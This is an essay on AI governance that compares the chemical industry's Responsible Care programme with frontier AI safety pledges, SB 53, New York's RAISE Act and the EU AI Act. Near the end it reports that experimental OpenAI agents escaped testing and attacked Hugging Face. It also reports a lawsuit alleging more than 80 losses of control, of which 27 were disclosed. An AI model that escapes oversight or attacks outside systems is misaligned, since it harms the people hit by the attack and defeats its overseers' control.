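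The codes set out what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

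In 1992 campaigners tested members' openness by telephoning 192 of their plants and asking nine questions about safety and environmental policies, which the programme required members to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent of the plants responded and that 17 percent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers. When the campaigners repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

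### Pollution under self-assessment

The pollution data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register. Since 1987, the law has required American factories that handle more than a set amount of listed toxic chemicals to report their releases to it, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

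To compare such different plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated each year's expected pollution for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate.

King and Lenox found that the programme had attracted the dirtier companies. Members tended to be large, well known and in heavily polluting branches, and they polluted more than similar companies in the same branch. King and Lenox suggest that such companies had the most to gain from joining, because a member could say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice, and because a shared code made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

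The worry about the AI pledges has been that careful companies are more likely to sign. The chemical case shows that selection can also work the other way. Both may be true of AI, since the companies that score best on disclosure also build the most powerful models.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period. They are therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement. From 1990 onwards, the average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members.

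King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme mainly helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefits. But it would also mean that non-members did more to meet the programme's commitments than the members who had made them.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Someone who compared only members, before and after they joined, might have credited the pledge instead. The American Chemistry Council still publishes figures of this kind in *Protecting the Environment*, which reports that members cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent between 2017 and 2023 but gives no figure for other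 companies.

### Separating the pledge from the companies that joined

Slow progress among members could reflect the kind of company that joined rather than the effect of joining. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, for example, Dow's plant in Louisiana would also enter the programme, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The researchers used only this kind of variation in membership to estimate the effect of joining.

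In a draft paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a simple comparison showed members' plants emitting about 20 percent more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants. Correcting for which companies chose to join reduced the gap to 3 to 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, so most of the original gap came from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. At the most favourable end of the draft's margin of error, membership cut pollution by only 2 percent.

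The final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, was less favourable to the programme. The researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The exact figure deserves little weight because the estimates differ so much between versions. The method also assumes that a company's plants do not learn from one another how to pollute less. That is a strong assumption about a programme meant to spread good practice, although the researchers' statistical checks did not contradict it. But neither version, nor King and Lenox's study, shows that the early programme reduced pollution on average.

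### Why accidents may have been different

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year between 1988 and 2001, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

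The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The researchers report that accidents involving industrial processes or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice their main estimate of the fall in all accidents. Taken literally, this would mean that other accidents became more common.

A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. The temptation to neglect safety is therefore weaker than the temptation to pollute, as in the two payoff examples. A company that wants fewer accidents but doesn't know how to prevent them can benefit from a rival's advice without any threat of punishment, and the association held workshops where members could share such advice.

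The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What the auditors changed

According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002 as the law caught up, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. King and Lenox's findings may have contributed to the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited their research with a direct role.

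The association decided in 2002 to require certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting environmental goals and checking its progress. The auditors don't certify that the company's emissions are below any particular level.

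Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) estimated the effect of certification by comparing the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. They found no statistically discernible effect in the published version, which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010.

In the 2013 draft's data, members' and non-members' average emissions fell by about the same percentage after certification. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant, but this can mislead as a measure of success because members had started from a much higher level. The draft also contains signs of a larger effect in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed several years to work.

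Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. This is weaker evidence than the result on pollution, because serious accidents are rare. Even the larger sample in their 2014 draft contained only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. The audits could have prevented several accidents without the researchers being able to detect it.

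In that draft, Li and colleagues argued that audits help where a pledge is failing, as it was on pollution, and add little where it already works, as it did on safety. They relied on early evidence that certification had cut members' pollution, but the published study did not confirm it.

Research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification, is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001 cut pollution more than others. One possible reason for the difference is that companies chose ISO certification, while the association required every member to be certified. Companies that volunteer for an audit may be more willing to act on its findings.

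### Coordination alone, and with monitoring

Before 2005, Responsible Care was close to a pure coordinated pledge. It seems to have reduced accidents for a time, but not pollution. The outside audits added monitoring, but researchers have found no clear further improvement in accidents or pollution.

That is weak evidence at most against monitoring in general. Anyone could already look up a plant's emissions in the public register, so the auditors added information only about procedures. Most of the programme's content had also become law by then, which left less for the audits to improve. Auditors might make more difference in an industry where outsiders know very little.

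King and Lenox had argued that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The auditors were outsiders, but they could not fine a company or close a plant. The American nuclear industry comes closer to having such sanctions. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives their operators report cards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, calls the industry an "unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". The industry's mutual insurer covers only the institute's members. A federal regulator can also act on what the inspectors find. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the regulator an assessment, which in one case led to a shutdown.

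The threat of a penalty probably helped, but King and Lenox note that nuclear power also had fewer companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. We therefore can't attribute the institute's better record to sanctions alone.

A pledge may also weaken government enforcement. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. If officials treat a signature as a sign of good conduct, a company can benefit from signing without changing how it operates.

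### How far the comparison applies to AI

Several differences favour the AI pledges. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord, compared with about 180 in the chemical association, so each can watch the others more easily and has more to lose if the industry's reputation suffers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry groups can help make frontier AI safer. The accord also has auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which is more useful than checking only that it has a management system. Some AI failures also hurt the developer directly, as industrial accidents do. A company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may be sued, so it has reason to learn from its rivals how to prevent this.

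But the small number of companies makes the pledges harder to evaluate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves few outsiders for comparison. With six signatories, even a large effect could be hard to distinguish from chance. Chemical accidents were already too few for precise estimates, and the worst AI accidents would be much rarer.

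A more serious problem is the lack of an agreed measure of harm. A law made members and non-members of Responsible Care report the same chemicals in the same units, so researchers could show that the programme was not reducing pollution. AI developers have no equivalent register, and a company may score better on tests or publish more reports while its models become more dangerous. Counting incidents in which a model enters outside systems without permission would be one place to start. But the count would mislead if only the companies that looked for such incidents found and reported them.

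Without such a measure, auditors matter more. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, argues that some technical attestations mean little unless an independent body certifies them. Responsible Care suggests that even certification may not be enough if auditors check only procedures.

Competition also makes AI developers less likely to keep their pledges. Cutting pollution cost a chemical company money, but it did not usually mean giving up its best product while a rival took the lead. The stop clause could mean that for an AI developer, so it is harder to keep than the pollution code. The chemical companies that signed that code seem to have followed it no better than companies that never signed.

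## How promises made alone and duties set by law have fared

How well the AI pledges have held depends on what they are compared with. Companies have also made safety promises alone, and since August 2025 laws have required some of what the pledges ask for, with fines for noncompliance. The comparison is uneven because the best-known promises made alone concerned computing power and military customers, while the laws mostly concern documents. Publishing a safety framework allows the most useful comparison, since companies have done it alone, under the Seoul pledge and under law.

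### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, 16 days before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team to research "superalignment", meaning how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Its goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Computing power is scarce at every frontier developer, and keeping this promise meant that OpenAI could not use the team's share to train or run products.

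The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

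The wording makes a breach hard to prove. "Secured to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023, so the promised share of OpenAI's computing power shrank as the company bought more chips. If its computing power grew fivefold, a fifth of the old total would be only 4 percent of the new one. OpenAI also did not say whether the team would get its share at once or over the four years, which would come to 5 percent of the 2023 total each year if spread evenly. OpenAI could argue that it has until July 2027, and that safety research elsewhere in the company counts. It published no figures on what the team received, so the public learned of the shortfall only when the team's leaders left.

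### The bans on military use

The restrictions on military use were easier to track because the companies had published them. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, though their original restrictions differed more than this summary suggests.

| Company | Earlier restriction | Change | Time it lasted |
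|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "weapons development" or "military and warfare" (by March 2023) | 10 January 2024: no use to "harm yourself or others", with weapons as an example | At least 9 months |
| Anthropic | No use for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, whoever the customer (2023) | June 2024: Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" for selected government customers | About a year |
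| Meta | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" (18 July 2023) | 4 November 2024: same wording, but American national security agencies and their contractors are exempt | 15 months |
| Google | No weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people (7 June 2018) | 4 February 2025: list of banned uses gone; "appropriate human oversight" instead | Nearly 6 years 8 months |

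Only OpenAI and Meta had banned military use as such. Google adopted its rule after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but said at the time that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. When it dropped the rule, it cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

The four changes came within 13 months of one another. They may have spread like a breach in the coordination game, with each company that began to serve the armed forces making it more expensive for the others to abstain. A common cause could also explain the sequence, because the American government was becoming a large customer for this kind of AI. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's rule lasted longest, but for most of that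 time there was much less government business to turn down.

Anthropic later kept a narrower restriction. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. No rival had promised to do the same, and no law required it. A company can therefore keep a restriction it set alone even when doing so loses it a contract, although Anthropic had already given up the broader restriction by then.

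Anthropic may not be able to tell whether customers respect its limits. An interviewer asked Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human kept the final decision. He may be right, but Anthropic was relying on its customer's account of a use it could not observe.

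### What the American laws require

California was the first state to turn the main Seoul promises into binding rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

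California's AI safety law requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists the other main duties. The company must review the framework every year. Before it releases or modifies a frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

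An analysis for the California Legislature lists three grounds for a fine under SB 53: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The third is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments. A company still decides what to promise, but it can now be fined for breaking that promise. It can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law partly because a company can change its obligations by publishing an updated policy.

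New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table draws mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours in an emergency |
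| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as one that could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws together amount to a national standard because the leading developers sell in all three states. OpenAI has endorsed that outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this kind of law, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

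### The EU law and its code of practice

The EU AI Act reaches more companies because it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3 percent is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

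Companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they are meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

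Meta must still show in another way that it obeys the Act, whereas it would have had no obligation if it had refused to sign the Seoul commitments.

The code also calls for less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model before release, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

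### Publishing, with and without a penalty

All three companies that published a safety framework on their own before Seoul still had one in 2026. There is no sign yet that law has led any of the eight signatories that ignored the Seoul deadline to publish one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, to do so. No count since METR's in December 2025 has covered the other six.

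The main reason is probably that the American laws do not cover them. Start-ups such as Inflection and 01.AI are unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. IBM and Samsung have far more than that, but neither is known to have trained a model above the computing threshold. California's law mostly applies to companies that had already published.

The EU rules probably cover Mistral, but the code does not require it to publish its whole framework. Mistral may therefore be complying with a law backed by fines while still breaking its Seoul pledge, which carries no penalty. No company that ignored the Seoul deadline has yet faced a fine for not publishing, so it is unclear how one would respond.

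The evidence on model reports is also mixed. OpenAI and Google resumed publishing reports on release day after the EU duties began but before California's SB 53 took effect, so the California law could have helped only if the companies were acting in anticipation of it. If xAI did launch Grok 4.5 without a model card six months after SB 53 came into force, a possible $1 million fine was not enough to make it publish on time.

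That is not very surprising given the size of the fine. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and the leading developers take in that much far faster. If launching a day earlier is worth more than $1 million, a company that cares only about money would pay the fine. Most companies probably care about more than the money, since a finding that they broke a safety law could drive away customers or lead to other lawsuits.

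### Whether the law made promises weaker

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company could replace "we will not release a model that fails this test" with "we may consider further safeguards", which it could hardly break. This may already be happening, since several frameworks have become vaguer in the past two years.

The dates do not support legal risk under SB 53 as the main explanation for the weaker stop clauses. Google and OpenAI revised theirs in February and April 2025, months before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic and Meta revised theirs after it took effect, but Anthropic explained its reasons in detail, and legal risk was not prominent among them. The fine also seems too small to justify rewriting a safety policy. A company that saw a 10 percent chance of breaking a numerical limit and paying the maximum of $1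 million for one violation would expect to lose $100,000.

The explanation fits xAI better. The company kept its two numerical limits when it adapted its framework to SB 53 but dropped them when it drew on the EU code. The possible fines are much larger under the EU Act than under SB 53. This is only an inference from timing, and xAI may simply have found the limits inconvenient.

Anthropic keeps its framework for complying with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This could protect ambitious promises, because a company may be more willing to write down a difficult goal if it won't be fined for missing it. It also lets the company keep its hardest promises outside the document that the state can enforce.

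An early dispute over SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Such an accusation could now in principle bring a fine, whereas a year earlier it could have brought only bad publicity. However, OpenAI can avoid another such accusation by rewriting the ambiguous passage in its favour.

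Overall, frameworks have become longer and more detailed but not much firmer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

### The Hugging Face attack and the first big lawsuit

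In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. The attack might have tested SB 53, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider it serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason is probably an amendment that, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". In the final law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

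The EU rules may be broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report this attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that wants to reassure the public may prefer a law that also binds its competitors. Less than three months later, the state accused OpenAI of withholding the kind of information that a stronger reporting law would require.

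On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

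OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the state (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, and describes the company's answers to its subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

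The title page of the complaint cites two older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation of the unfair practices law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants an order to end the alleged practices. That order might cost OpenAI more than any fine because it could slow the testing of new models.

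If a court finds in this suit that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, companies could be penalized for misleading statements about safety even without a special AI law. This would make some voluntary promises more binding, but it would also give cautious lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

This case is the closest California has publicly come to enforcing AI safety duties against a frontier developer. By early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under SB 53 or the EU rules for general-purpose models. However, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly.

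*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, helps explain why there has been so little to enforce. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose how well they work, and government bodies are supposed to verify the results. Ten months after the law took effect, the report still treats basic questions as open, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

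The report also calls on California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The OpenAI case supports that recommendation. If the state's figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents, and officials learned of the rest through a separate investigation that the attorney general had to open.

### What legislators left out

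SB 53 has been easy for careful companies to accept because it requires much of what they were already doing. Anthropic supported the bill, and the experts whose report shaped it had stressed alignment with leading safety practices, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. It is therefore hard to tell whether those companies are complying because of the law or continuing as before. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable, but starting with transparency also means that the first laws contain few burdensome requirements.

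California legislators had considered stricter requirements than those in SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-weight models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public assessments of the models companies use internally with confidential summaries for the state.

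New York came closest to putting the stop clause into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only on condition of a negotiated amendment, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended law closely follows California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the duties the three states share contains no such ban, so the ban seems to have been dropped before it applied to anyone.

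The companies' own frameworks lost their firmest promises to stop over roughly the same period. In both cases, the terms that were weakened or dropped were those most likely to delay a product, although legislators also had other concerns, such as whether the rules were workable and whether they would hurt smaller developers.

Illinois went further than the other two states on audits. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The signatories of the September 2026 accord have promised to hire auditors a year earlier, but the accord sets none of those rules. If their first audits are superficial, comparing them with the audits required in Illinois should show it.

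The EU code contains the nearest legal equivalent to the stop clause. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as at Seoul, but under the code the AI Office can demand information, test the model and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and the Commission can impose a fine. These powers took effect only four months ago, and there is no public case of their being used to overrule a company that had judged its own model safe enough.
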